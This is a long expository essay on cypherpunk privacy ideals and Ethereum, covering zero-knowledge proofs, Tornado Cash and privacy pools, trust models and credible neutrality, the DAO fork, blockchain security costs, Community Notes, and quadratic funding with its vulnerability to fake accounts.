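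Hughes's argument for building private systems starts from free speech. Both parties to a deal remember it, and either can talk about it. He rejects laws against this because he considers free speech even more fundamental to an open society than privacy. People can therefore protect information about themselves only by not handing it over, but most electronic systems make them reveal it by identifying them automatically. Governments and companies benefit from what they learn and won't give it up out of kindness. Hughes concludes that people who want private systems have to build them, and writes that "Cypherpunks write code." They would publish it free for anyone to use, and he believed no one could shut down a widely dispersed system.

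The premise about companies was too pessimistic. WhatsApp, owned by Facebook's parent company, gave more than a billion people end-to-end encryption in 2016. But it used a protocol that independent programmers had already written and published for the messaging app Signal, which fits Hughes's advice rather well.

A bigger weakness is that writing code does not by itself give people privacy. PGP, a free encryption program from 1991, was meant to give everyone cryptographic keys. In *Make Ethereum Cypherpunk Again*, his December 2023 essay on Ethereum's ideals, Buterin judges that it largely failed to do so over several decades. Millions of people then got keys through cryptocurrency because they wanted the money that came with them, and he hopes those keys can now also be used for private email and messaging. He adds that money can also drive out other uses. When transaction fees on Ethereum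 passed $100, gamblers were the main users still willing to pay.

Hughes concedes near the end of the manifesto that code is not enough. He writes that privacy extends only as far as "the cooperation of one's fellows in society" and has to be part of a social contract. Narula (2025) gives the example of two people who use Signal with disappearing messages, and then one of them takes a screenshot and shares it. The encryption worked, but it didn't keep their conversation private.

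People also have to cooperate by using these systems. Anonymity means being one of many people who might have done something, so the only user of an anonymous system isn't anonymous. When Hughes writes that "we can't get privacy unless we all do", he is describing something like a public good, because each new user makes the others a little safer.

### Citizenship without a name

Thirty years later, Buterin wrote in *My techno-optimism* that the private online life David Friedman had predicted in *Future Imperfect* seemed far from guaranteed. Spam has pushed most email into the hands of a few large providers, and many sites demand a login or block the services that hide a user's location. Sites that have no other way to keep out abusers ask everyone who they are. *Anonymous credentials* (2026) adds a legal cause, as 25 US states and at least a dozen countries now require some sites to check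 their users' ages.

A nightclub wristband is a physical version of a private age check. The doorman checks an ID and hands over a wristband, and the bartender sees only the wristband. A blind signature can produce a digital equivalent, but each one works only once and carries a single fact. A site might need to know that a customer is over 25 and lives in the United States but not in New York. A digital driver's license could prove all of that, but showing the whole license would also reveal the customer's address and eye color.

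Zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographers introduced in the same year as Chaum's article, let the customer prove only what the site needs. The numbers from the blind signature are enough to show how one can work. Suppose Alice wants to convince a shop that she has the bank's signature on note 2 without revealing that it is 18. (Louis Guillou and Jean-Jacques Quisquater published this method in 1988.)

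1. Alice picks a random number, 7, and sends the shop its cube, 343, which leaves 13.
2. The shop tosses a coin. On heads it asks for the random number, and on tails for the random number multiplied by the signature.
3. On heads Alice sends 7, and the shop checks that 7³ leaves 13. On tails she sends 7 × 18 = 126, which leaves 16. The shop checks that 16³ leaves 26, which is 13 × 2.

Anyone who can answer both questions must know the signature, because dividing 16 by 7 gives 18 in this arithmetic. An impostor can prepare for only one question and gets caught half the time, so after 20 rounds with fresh random numbers the chance of fooling the shop is about one in a million. The shop sees only one answer per round and learns nothing about the signature. It could have made up an equally convincing record itself by choosing 16 first and working backwards to 13.

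Newer proofs, called ZK-SNARKs, provide this kind of assurance in one short message and can cover almost any computation. Buterin's example in the 2023 essay is a passport. The chip in a modern passport holds the owner's details and the issuing state's digital signature on them. The owner's phone can prove that it has validly signed details and that the nationality field has a certain value, without revealing anything else. In *ZKpassport*, Elliot and Madzou (2024) presented such a system at Ethereum's developer conference. Progress has been slow, partly because governments sign their credentials with algorithms that weren't designed for such proofs, as explained by ISRG, the non-profit behind the web security service Let's Encrypt.

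Perfect anonymity makes copied credentials hard to detect. If a thief clones an ordinary login, the site may notice one customer arriving from five countries. With anonymous proofs, every visit looks the same, so many bots could use one stolen license. *Anonymous credentials* describes several remedies. Google's scheme ties each credential to a security chip in the phone, but the whole system is then only as secure as its least secure phone. Another method hides a random key inside the credential and uses it to generate a fixed set of serial numbers, so that a site can reject repeats without learning whose they are.

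Zupass, built for a 2023 gathering called Zuzalu, used a related idea to let residents prove that they belonged to Zuzalu without revealing who they were. Each resident got just one random identity per poll, so they could vote anonymously but not twice. Buterin sees such systems as a way past the "false binary" in which a system is either anonymous but risky or safe because it identifies people. He also regards cryptocurrency as a good place to test them, since its users have a lot of money to protect and don't want to rely on a central guardian. In his 2025 essay, he counts the use of these proofs in government ID and social media among d/acc's advances.

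Later that year he became more cautious. Biometric Update's *Ethereum co-founder warns of privacy risks in ZK-based one-ID-per-person systems* covers an essay in which he argues that limiting each person to one identity is risky even when a zero-knowledge proof hides the name. People often protect themselves by keeping several accounts, which such a rule can prevent. A government or employer could also force someone to reveal the secret behind their single identity, exposing everything they had done under it. Chaum's own plan had a similar limit. He proposed an "is-a-person" organization that would check thumbprints to make sure nobody got two sets of pseudonyms.

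The Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that has supported the network from its beginning, made a similar argument in its 2026 mandate. The mandate calls it "naive" to wrap an official ID in a zero-knowledge proof and declare the problem solved. A forum that only needs to deter spam doesn't require proof that its members are citizens. Members could instead prove that they own some ether, or put down a deposit that they lose if they misbehave. This avoids dependence on governments, but it favors people with money, who can afford many deposits. For applications that do need identity, the mandate recommends accepting evidence from many independent sources, including a person's social connections.

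The mandate also names the Mohists, a school of philosophers in ancient China, as an ancestor. They wrote manuals on fortifying cities and distributed them widely because they believed stronger defenses everywhere would reduce suffering. The Foundation compares its own work to writing these manuals, but it declines to judge who the attacker is and join the fight, as the Mohists did.

### Tornado Cash

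Ethereum lets people make digital payments without a bank, but the payments are public. Anyone who pays a colleague in ether can look up the balance and history of the colleague's account. Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts released in 2019, uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide which deposit a withdrawal came from.

A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 10 ether, together with the fingerprint of a secret number. Later the user opens a new account and proves that they know the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which, and the contract pays out 10 ether. Withdrawing a deposit reveals its single serial number, so nobody can withdraw it twice. If a thousand people have deposited, an observer with no other clues has a one in a thousand chance of matching a withdrawal to its source. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the contracts, and after that nobody, including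 them, could stop someone from using the contracts.

In March 2022 North Korea's Lazarus Group stole more than $600 million from Ronin, a network built for an online game. According to the US Treasury, the group laundered more than $455 million of that through the mixer Tornado Cash. The Treasury imposed sanctions on the mixer that August, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said that more than $7 billion had been laundered through Tornado Cash, but that was roughly all the money that had ever passed through it. The analytics firm Elliptic traced about $1.5 billion to crime. Buterin said he had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine without exposing the recipients.

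Hughes had predicted that no one could shut down a widely dispersed system, and the contracts did keep running. But GitHub took down the code, the website went offline and many ordinary users left, so those who stayed had fewer people to hide among. Dutch police also arrested one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, within days, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to more than five years in prison for money laundering.

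In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the software. The law allowed the Treasury to block property, and the judges held that software nobody can own, alter or switch off is not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

That did not end the case against Roman Storm, another of the developers. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions, so prosecutors could try him again on both. In September Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. The slogan "Cypherpunks write code" rested on the assumption that the government would target the code, but the government won part of its case against a programmer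 after losing its case against the code he helped write.

### Privacy pools

In September 2023 Buterin and four co-authors, including the Tornado Cash contributor Ameen Soleimani, published *Blockchain Privacy and Regulatory Compliance*. In it they proposed "privacy pools", a way to separate honest users from thieves without identifying either.

Suppose Alice, Bob, Carl, David and Eve each deposit one coin, and Eve's is stolen. In Tornado Cash, each withdrawal proves only that the coin came from one of the five. In a privacy pool, the user also names a shorter list of deposits, called an association set, and proves that their own is on it. Alice can list her own deposit and those of Bob, Carl and David. The exchange that receives her coin learns that it isn't Eve's, but not which of the four deposited it. Eve can use only a list that includes her own deposit, and an exchange may refuse that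 list.

This leaves honest users with a slightly smaller crowd to hide in, so an observer's chance of guessing correctly rises from one in five to one in four. That chance rises further as lists exclude more people. The scheme also depends on someone noticing a theft before the thief withdraws, so the paper suggests making new deposits wait before they join a list.

In the paper, users choose their own lists, and several providers may compete to compile them. The company 0xbow launched a stricter version on Ethereum in March 2025. 0xbow maintains the list, and depositors it rejects can withdraw their money only publicly, to the account it came from.

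One principle in the Ethereum Foundation's mandate supports a cypherpunk objection to privacy pools, although the mandate does not discuss them. It accepts, as Hughes did, that people often want to prove things about themselves, but holds that they should do so on top of "freely available, unconditional privacy". Privacy pools can make privacy conditional. If every exchange demands the proof, Alice is no longer choosing to provide it, and whoever compiles the list decides who may have privacy. A government could press the compiler to remove people who had donated to the opposition. Those donors would have no better way than Eve to prove their innocence, and the exchange could not tell them apart from her.

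Buterin's side replies that if exchanges can't tell Alice's coin from Eve's, they may refuse both, and a privacy tool whose money nobody accepts protects very few people. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how many recipients insist on the proof. It remains a voluntary disclosure of the kind Hughes wanted as long as plenty of them accept coins without it, but once nearly all of them require it, the list works as a license. Competing lists would help, but only if recipients accept more than one of them.

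Privacy pools are closer to Chaum's ideas than to May's. Chaum had already planned for what he called negative credentials, facts people would rather not show, such as a record of fraud. He proposed certificates stating that no serious abuse had occurred, which people could present under a pseudonym. He accepted that central clearinghouses would issue them, provided the clearinghouses could not link a person's other dealings. In Buterin's sketch of a cypherpunk Ethereum, privacy pools serve the same purpose by preventing known bad actors from hiding among everyone else's transactions.

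## Trust minimization and credible neutrality

Trust minimization means designing a system to work while relying on as few people as possible to behave well. Many people in cryptocurrency would prefer to rely on nobody. Buterin observed in *Visions, Part 2* (2015) that the average enthusiast would probably name as a blockchain's main advantage that it "does not require trust". No real system meets that standard. For example, an exchange that accepts a coin from a privacy pool relies on whoever compiled the list of clean deposits.

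### Counting the people a system relies on

Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who coined the term "smart contract" in the 1990s, made an early argument for this aim in *Trusted Third Parties are Security Holes* (2001). He argued that designers who assume a "trusted third party" leave a security hole that someone else has to fix, usually at great expense. He had built one such third party himself, a certificate authority, which is a company that vouches that a website's public key belongs to that website. The market leader, Verisign, charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the encryption software cost a few dollars. Because secure websites had to have a certificate, the authorities also decided who could run a secure website.

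Szabo recommends replacing the word "trusts" with "is vulnerable to", a suggestion he credits to Alan Karp and Mark Miller, among others. Ten years later, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued a false certificate for Google, which someone used to spy on Gmail users in Iran. Those users had been vulnerable to DigiNotar without having heard of it. Browser makers now push authorities to record every certificate in public logs. The web still depends on certificate authorities, but one observer watching the logs can catch a false certificate.

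Szabo didn't think designers could remove every such dependence, and he advised them to leave some small security holes alone. SSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers, accepts a slight risk of impersonation the first time two machines connect. Accepting that risk spared users the cost of certificates, and Szabo knew of no case of anyone exploiting it.

In his 2020 essay "Trust Models", Buterin defines trust as "the use of any assumptions about the behavior of other people". He asks how many people have to behave as expected, out of how many, what would motivate them, and how badly the system fails if they don't. A bank's ledger is "1 of 1", since everything depends on the bank. A blockchain needs an honest majority. Some systems work if any one of many participants is honest. He considers these much closer to needing no trust, because users can switch to another participant if the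 one they rely on disappears or turns malicious.

Suppose a system has ten participants, and each is honest with probability 0.8. If they act independently, the chance that all ten are dishonest is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The chance that at least six are honest is about 0.97, and the chance that all ten are is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. An honest majority becomes more likely as the group grows. Among a hundred such participants, the chance that fewer than 51 are honest is about two in a hundred billion. But if each participant is honest with probability 0.4, a larger group makes an honest majority less likely. At least six of ten are then honest about 17 percent of the time, and at least 51 of a hundred less than 2 percent of the time.

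These calculations depend heavily on the participants being independent. Ten companies may run the same software, rent computers from the same provider or answer to the same government. Suppose that one time in ten, a shared cause corrupts all of them at once, and that otherwise each is honest with probability 8/9. Each company is still honest 80 percent of the time, but the system's chances change a great deal.

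| Honest participants needed | Independent | One shared cause | All behave alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 | 0.9999999 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| At least 6 of 10 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| All 10 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

The shared cause makes the safest design fail about a million times as often. Adding participants who share the same weakness does not fix this. A designer would gain more from finding participants in different countries who run different software.

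The consequences of failure matter as much as the odds. Buterin distinguishes a liveness failure, in which users temporarily can't do something such as withdraw money, from a safety failure, in which something happens that the system was meant to prevent, such as a theft. A system can have a different trust model for each kind of failure. David Chaum's "mixes", for example, are relays that pass a message along a chain to hide who sent it. Szabo points out that one trustworthy relay is enough to protect the sender's privacy, but every relay has to work or the message is lost. With the independent participants in the table, privacy would be almost certain and delivery would fail nearly nine times in ten. That can still be acceptable, because a sender can resend a lost message but can't undo a leak.

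### Neutrality that people can see

Even if nobody can corrupt a system, its rules may favor its designer's friends. In a 2020 essay for the online magazine Nakamoto, Buterin calls a mechanism credibly neutral if anyone can easily see from its design that it doesn't favor or disfavor particular people. "Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH" is credibly neutral, but "Bob gets 1000 coins" is not, even if Bob has earned them. Buterin also gives four rules for building such mechanisms.

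1. **Leave specific people and outcomes out of the rules.** The participants' choices should determine who gains.
2. **Publish the code and let anyone verify that it runs as published.** The participants' own inputs can stay private.
3. **Keep it simple.** With fifty interacting settings, a designer can probably find some combination that helps a chosen group. With one or two, this is much harder.
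4. **Change it rarely.** A designer who sets a rule years in advance doesn't know whom it will help, but every revision is a new chance to favor somebody.

People join a currency, a voting system or a social network only if they expect others to stay, so everyone has to see that the rules are fair and that everyone else sees it too. If half the players in an honest lottery suspect that it is rigged, the other half have a reason to leave, even if they have checked the machine themselves. Buterin therefore wants neutrality to be obvious even to an uneducated observer who is hearing hostile propaganda about the system.

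Credible neutrality is a narrower idea than fairness. Paying everyone the same for mining a block favors people with cheap electricity, and Buterin accepts that no mechanism is completely neutral. Credible neutrality also doesn't guarantee good results. In the Nakamoto essay, he cites patents as a rule that many people consider neutral but terrible, and he criticizes purists who would rather leave a problem unsolved than solve it imperfectly. Early blockchains paid miners generously and developers nothing, because it is easier to verify who mined a block than who improved the code. He doubts that the last fifth of the miners contributed more than the developers did. He hoped that new mechanisms, including quadratic funding for public goods, would narrow such gaps.

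Decentralization is also separate from credible neutrality. One auctioneer can run a credibly neutral auction if the rules are public and anyone can check the bids. Thousands of independent computers can still execute a rule that favors one person, such as giving Bob 1,000 coins. Coin voting, in which each coin carries one vote, can appear neutral without being decentralized. Anyone can buy coins, but Buterin suspects that coin voting has seemed safe from hostile buyers only because a tight group of insiders holds so many of the coins.

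### The DAO

In spring 2016, more than 11,000 people put about 12 million ether, then worth some $150 million, into an investment fund called The DAO (decentralized autonomous organization). The fund had no managers. A smart contract held the money, and investors voted on how to spend it.

The contract had a flaw: it sent an investor's ether before reducing the investor's recorded balance. On 17 June an attacker withdrew money to a program that responded to each payment by immediately requesting another. Because the balance had not yet changed, the contract kept paying. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million.

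Anyone could have read the code beforehand, and several people had warned about this type of bug. Five days before the theft, the company that had written the contract announced that the bug put none of the fund's money at risk. Buterin classifies software bugs as "few of N", meaning that a few competent reviewers out of many have to notice the mistake. In this case reviewers gave the warning, but nobody acted on it in time.

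The fund's rules kept the attacker from moving the money for about a month. On 20 July, Ethereum's developers released a change to the network's software, known as a hard fork, that moved the ether from The DAO's accounts to a new contract where investors could claim refunds. It didn't alter anyone else's transactions. Most users and miners adopted the change, but a minority kept running the old software, on which the attacker still owned the money. That network became Ethereum Classic.

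Opponents of the fork said that a neutral platform can't judge between its users' contracts. Under The DAO's terms, the code overrode any description of it in English, and someone claiming to be the attacker wrote an open letter calling the withdrawals a legitimate use of the contract. A manifesto circulated among Ethereum Classic's supporters listed neutrality, openness and immutability as things a blockchain must preserve. Opponents also called the fork a bailout for insiders. Buterin had been one of The DAO's curators, who vetted the accounts that could receive its money. In an informal poll weighted by ether, 87 percent of the votes favored the fork, but only about 5 percent of all ether took part.

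Supporters replied that nobody had meant the contract to work this way, and that neutrality didn't oblige them to keep running software that rewarded a theft. The fork was voluntary, since anyone who objected could stay on the old network and keep the same coins there.

By the rules Buterin published four years later, the opponents had the better argument about neutrality. The fork was public and easy to check, but it singled out particular accounts and changed the result after everyone knew the outcome. The supporters' case rests on efficacy, since doing nothing would have left a thief with more than 4 percent of all ether. Their claim that the fork was exceptional has held up fairly well. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed code that several hundred wallets depended on, freezing about 514,000 ether worth some $150 million. The victims included a company run by one of Ethereum's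 co-founders, but the community rejected a proposal to recover the funds.

The fork also showed that a blockchain's users depend on its community, which Buterin's count of miners leaves out. A speaker in the 2017 talk *Bitcoin mining and security models* observed that Bitcoin owners ultimately trust the community not to rewrite the rules, for example by raising the limit of 21 million coins. Ethereum's users learned in 2016 that their community would rewrite a result if enough of them objected strongly.

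Buterin later proposed a more principled use of forks, for systems that coin holders govern by voting. If a majority votes for a ruinous attack, the other users can start a new copy of the network and destroy the coins that voted for it. Only coins that take part in governance would be at risk. Unlike with the DAO fork, coin holders would know beforehand what kind of conduct would be penalized, though users would still have to decide what counts as an attack.

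### What trust costs without courts

Eric Budish, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues in *Trust at Scale* (2024) that blockchain security is far too expensive. Bitcoin miners compete for rewards by running computers, and new miners keep joining until their total costs roughly equal the rewards. If the network pays out P dollars a day, miners therefore spend about P dollars a day. An attacker who wants to outvote them has to match that spending, so an attack lasting t days costs about P × t. The network is safe only if P × t is more than the attacker could gain.

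In recent years Bitcoin has paid its miners about $36 million a day, so a day-long attack becomes worthwhile once the prize exceeds roughly that amount. To deter a theft of $1 billion, the network would have to pay miners $1 billion a day, or $365 billion a year, whether or not anyone attacked. Even a smaller prize may justify an attack, because a successful attacker also collects the miners' rewards.

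Budish compares this to a bank that protects itself only by hiring guards. An ordinary bank needs few guards, because the police can reinforce them and a court can jail the robbers afterwards. One police force and one court system protect thousands of banks at once. Bitcoin has no such shared protection, so it has to keep its full defense in place at all times.

Attacks on smaller networks fit the theory. In August 2020 attackers rented more computing power than Ethereum Classic's other miners had and used it to spend about $5.6 million worth of coins twice. The analytics firm Bitquery estimated that the rented power cost about $200,000.

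Buterin had made a similar complaint in a 2016 blog post that Budish quotes. He rejected the idea that a network should spend X every day to discourage attackers of size X, partly because it "fails to realize the cypherpunk spirit". He meant that a system should cost far more to attack than to maintain, as encryption does. He was judging a technology by its offense-defense balance seven years before he proposed d/acc, and he took the standard from the cypherpunks. This is stronger evidence that they influenced d/acc than shared values alone.

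His remedy was proof of stake, which Ethereum adopted in 2022. Validators deposit ether instead of running costly computers, and they can lose the deposit if they cheat. Suppose they have deposited $90 billion and earn 3 percent a year. The network pays them about $7 million a day, but an attack that forfeits a third of the deposits costs the attackers $30 billion, about 4,000 times as much. Budish accepts that a loss of capital on this scale could make blockchain security cheaper than many transactions in traditional finance.

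He asks who would take the capital away. A court could do it, but then the system would depend on the law after all. The currency could collapse, but that would ruin everyone else along with the attackers, and some attackers might want that. The network's software could confiscate only the attackers' deposits. Budish and two computer scientists proved that this is impossible for a broad class of networks that includes Bitcoin. It is possible for a class that includes Ethereum, but only under additional assumptions. The blockchain company Nexus objects in *Honesty in Crypto* that the model still requires at least a third of participants to comply, and asks what guarantees that they will.

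Validators who control most of the deposits can also refuse to record the evidence against themselves. Honest users would then have to recognize the attack, agree on a different version of the ledger and move to it. In "Trust Models", Buterin relies on the community to reject attackers' chains that rewrite too much history or block transactions for too long. The cheaper form of security thus depends on the same collective judgment that Ethereum's users exercised after the DAO theft.

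Budish's criticism applies to blockchains with open, anonymous membership and does not affect most of d/acc. A vaccine maker, for example, can use courts and contracts. But the criticism weakens the hope that a blockchain could replace legal institutions where they are corrupt or absent. About three quarters of Bitcoin's transaction volume now involves exchanges, companies that customers have to trust.

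### Community Notes

In August 2023, three months before he proposed d/acc, Buterin wrote that Community Notes came closer to the values of crypto than anything else in the mainstream. It has no blockchain and one company runs it, but he liked that it uses a public rule, rather than an editor, to choose which corrections appear under posts on X.

Volunteers write the notes and rate one another's work. An early version of the system, then called Birdwatch, displayed a note if 84 percent of its ratings were favorable. A large enough group could pass that test by voting together. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described a replacement that estimates each rating as

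μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is how favorable ratings are in general, and i_u is how lenient a particular rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's slant is f_n, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The system ranks notes by i_n, the approval that neither leniency nor a shared viewpoint can explain. It infers raters' viewpoints from past ratings, without labels for which camp each rater belongs to.

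Suppose 80 raters have viewpoint +1 and 20 have viewpoint −1, all equally lenient, and μ is 0.2. All 80 in the larger camp like note A, and all 20 in the smaller camp reject it. Note B pleases three quarters of each camp. A simple count prefers A, by 80 percent to 75. To fit A's ratings, the model needs 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0, which give i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.5. B's ratings give i_n = 0.55 and f_n = 0. The basic rule for display, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), is that i_n must exceed 0.4 and f_n must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. B appears and A doesn't. (The real model also pulls scores toward zero, which holds back notes with few ratings.)

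Displayed notes seem to be accurate where experts have checked them. According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), medical professionals judged 97 percent of 205 notes about COVID-19 accurate, though that is only one subject, and one with good published sources. The same article adds that volunteers often rely on professional fact-checkers. Community Notes may therefore get worse if platforms use it as a reason to stop paying those professionals. Meta has already ended its American fact-checking programme and introduced a similar system.

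Community Notes' coverage is much weaker. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at SpaceXAI, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that about 10 percent of human-written notes with enough ratings are displayed and 9 percent are rejected. The other four fifths never reach a consensus either way. Since September 2025, outside developers and SpaceXAI itself have been able to submit AI-written notes, which has helped raise the number of notes displayed each day by 86 percent. In June 2026, 42 percent of the posts with a displayed note had notes only from AI writers, and 30 percent had notes only from people.

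Speed matters because most reposts happen early. One study found that reposts fall by 46 percent once a note is attached. If 80 percent of the reposts have already happened by then, the note prevents only about 9 percent of the total. SpaceXAI's AI writer now proposes its note first on 60 percent of the posts where someone else also writes one. Independent developers have found it harder to be early. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. Raters of every political leaning judged the AI notes more favorably on average, but X displayed only 13 percent of them, compared with 18 percent of the human notes. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and gathered fewer ratings.

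A shortage of ratings now limits Community Notes. In February 2026 X introduced notes that an AI drafts and volunteers help revise. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the revisions made these notes more helpful, but that they were still less likely to be displayed than other notes, largely because too few people rated them.

Community Notes does well on the first two of Buterin's four rules. The code contains no list of false claims or favored sources, and outsiders can check the results. De and colleagues reran the first stage of the scoring on the system's entire history in less than a day. It does worse on simplicity, since few users could explain the formula, let alone the filters around it, and the company can change the system whenever it likes. The company also operates the largest AI writer, which now produces 52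 percent of the notes that appear. That writer follows the same public rules as its competitors, and volunteers still decide which notes to display, but the company trained it on what raters have approved of in the past, so its notes may reproduce any blind spot the raters share.

### Deciding who the attacker is

Many defensive technologies work without anyone having to identify the attacker, so they are compatible with credible neutrality, which requires that a mechanism must not single anyone out. A cipher shuts out everyone who lacks the key, and an air filter removes a virus no matter who released it.

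Other defenses can specify a forbidden act in advance without naming who might commit it. An Ethereum validator that signs two conflicting blocks loses part of its deposit, and the two signatures are sufficient proof. Buterin's later idea for pausing AI hardware avoids choosing targets in another way, since the chips would need signatures to keep running and those signatures would authorize either all of them or none.

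Such a rule is much harder to write for deception. Community Notes replaces the judge with agreement between people who usually disagree. This keeps either camp from publishing notes without the other's support, but it doesn't ensure that the outcome is accurate. If most of one camp believes a false story about a vaccine, the correction may never appear. The 97 percent accuracy figure doesn't account for such missing corrections, because it covers only published notes. The model also places everyone on a single scale of viewpoints, "to avoid overfitting", according to X's documentation, quoted in *Two Fault Lines* (2026). A note that divides people along some other line, such as religion or nationality, could therefore look more neutral than it is.

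Organized groups can exploit the need for agreement. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel whose owner asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note correcting one of his posts. The note, which had been rated helpful, lost that status within about a day. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

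X could penalize people who vote together, but honest people who have read the same evidence also vote alike. Buterin's *Coordination, good and bad* (2020) argues more generally that colluders often behave just like people acting independently. Community Notes filters out raters who consistently depart from the consensus, as *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) describes. This catches saboteurs, but it can also exclude a minority that is right.

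Buterin's question about how many people have to behave, and out of how many, also applies to accusations. The US Treasury alone decided to sanction Tornado Cash. The DAO fork needed the cooperation of most of the Ethereum network, and a Community Note on X needs support from raters who usually disagree. Requiring wider agreement makes a false accusation less likely, but it also gives a real attacker more time and more people who might be persuaded to object.

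## Funding public goods and the difficulty of penalizing harms

Since 2019, groups of Ethereum users have run funding rounds in which a formula, rather than a committee, divides money among projects that benefit the public. In 2020, one of these rounds also let donors pay to take money away from projects they disliked. Many people hated this, and Buterin later used the episode to argue for building defenses instead of voting on who is to blame.

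### Why useful work goes unpaid

In 2014 researchers found a bug called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, free software that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Companies worth billions relied on OpenSSL, but it had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Hardly any companies paid, because they could use the software for free.

Security research has the same problem, since someone who finds a flaw can protect millions of users who never hear about it. Vaccine makers can at least charge for doses, but vaccines, like air filters, also protect people who haven't paid. A company has even less reason to prepare for a virus that may never appear, or to publish a recipe that its rivals could copy.

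Voluntary donations can fall far short of the amount that would be best for the group. Suppose a hundred people use the same program, and each gets 2√F dollars of benefit if its developers have F dollars to spend. The first dollar is worth $2 to each user, and later dollars are worth less. Users who think only of themselves stop donating when total donations reach $1, because another dollar would bring them less than a dollar of benefit. But every dollar also helps the other 99 users, so more spending is worthwhile for the group until the budget reaches $10,000. Each user then gets $200 of benefit at an average cost of $100.

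Governments can use taxes to close the funding gap for a public good if enough voters want it. Suppose 20 of 100 voters would each gain $30 from a $200 project and the other 80 would gain nothing. The project is worth three times its cost, but a tax of $2 each would lose 80 to 20.

### The formula

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, had proposed a voting system that takes account of how much people care. In quadratic voting, a person can buy several votes on one question, but n votes cost n², so one vote costs $1 and ten cost $100. Someone has to settle the list of questions beforehand, however. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, a paper they first circulated as "Liberal Radicalism", adapted the idea to projects that anyone can propose at any time. If donors give c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project receives

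(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If a hundred donors give $1 each, a project receives 100², or $10,000, whereas if one donor gives $100, it receives (√100)², or $100. A matching fund pays the difference between what donors give and what the project receives.

The formula follows from the free-rider problem, though it may look like a bonus for popularity. People often hold back because their own dollar changes little, even though they would gladly give if everyone else did too. Under this rule, when 100 people have given equal amounts, an extra cent from one of them brings the project an extra dollar, so that donor faces the same choice as if everyone else would add a cent too.

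In the example of the 100 users, each would now give $1, and the project would get the $10,000 it should have. In general, each donor gives until one more dollar for the project is worth, to that donor, √cᵢ divided by the sum of everyone's square roots. These fractions add up to 1, so once everyone has finished giving, another dollar for the project is worth exactly one dollar to all the donors together, which is when the group should stop spending.

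The proof assumes that donors know what a project is worth to them, act independently and ignore the cost of the matching. If the same 100 users had to pay the other $9,900 through an equal tax, and each considered their own share of it when donating, they would donate less and the project would get only about $2,500. Buterin and colleagues point out that this problem disappears if a philanthropist pays for the matching.

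### Limited money and fake donors

The formula also requires a way to identify donors. Someone who gives a project $100 from one account brings it $100. If they instead give $1 from each of 100 accounts, the project gets $10,000, and they may have set up the project to pay themselves.

Even wealthy philanthropists can't promise unlimited matching, so real funding rounds have a fixed pool. The organizers calculate how much the formula would add to each project's donations, then scale all the additions down by the same fraction to fit the pool. The table shows what happens to projects that have each raised $100 when the pool is $5,000.

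| Source of the $100 | Total under the full formula | Matching before the fraud | Matching after the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 donors of $1 | $10,000 | $4,024 | $2,230 |
| 25 donors of $4 | $2,500 | $976 | $541 |
| 1 donor of $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 fraudster with 100 accounts | $10,000 | – | $2,230 |

The pool limits the total loss, but the fraudster still turns $100 into $2,330, and the honest projects lose 45 percent of their matching. Buterin and colleagues calculated that when the pool covers a tenth of what the formula calls for, a fraudster needs more than ten accounts to make a profit. Their calculation leaves out the fraudster's own donations, which the fraudster's project also keeps, and two accounts are enough to make a profit when those are included.

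They considered identity checks essential, and experience has proved them right. In 2022, the funding platform Gitcoin flagged 16,073 of the 44,886 contributors to its fourteenth round as fake or duplicate accounts, according to the *GR14 Governance Brief*. Gitcoin estimated that it had prevented $879,000 in fraud. Many of the people behind these accounts seem to have wanted free tokens that other projects might later give to donors, rather than the matching money.

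Honest donors also strain the matching pool. Pasquini (2020) found in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* that Gitcoin's donors tended to spread small gifts across many projects, which used up the matching money early in each round. He also found a good deal of reciprocal backing, which may mean that some projects were trading donations, though friends supporting each other's work would produce the same pattern.

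### Gitcoin's fourth and fifth rounds

Gitcoin held its first quadratic funding round in February 2019. The round had a $25,000 matching pool and 200 donors, and provided $38,000 in total for open-source software, according to co-founder Kevin Owocki's history of the project, Owocki (2026), *gtc retrospective*.

Round 4, in January 2020, had $125,000 for technical projects and $75,000 for media. Tornado Cash, then a few months old, received about $31,000, one of the largest grants in the technical section. Buterin was pleased with that section, and noted in his review, which HackerNoon republished, that donors were supporting useful tools that the Ethereum Foundation had not funded.

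The media section was controversial. For the first few days the leader was @antiprosynth, a Twitter account that promoted Ethereum and argued with Bitcoin supporters. At its peak it was on course for more than $20,000 in matching funds, but later donations to other projects cut this to $11,316.

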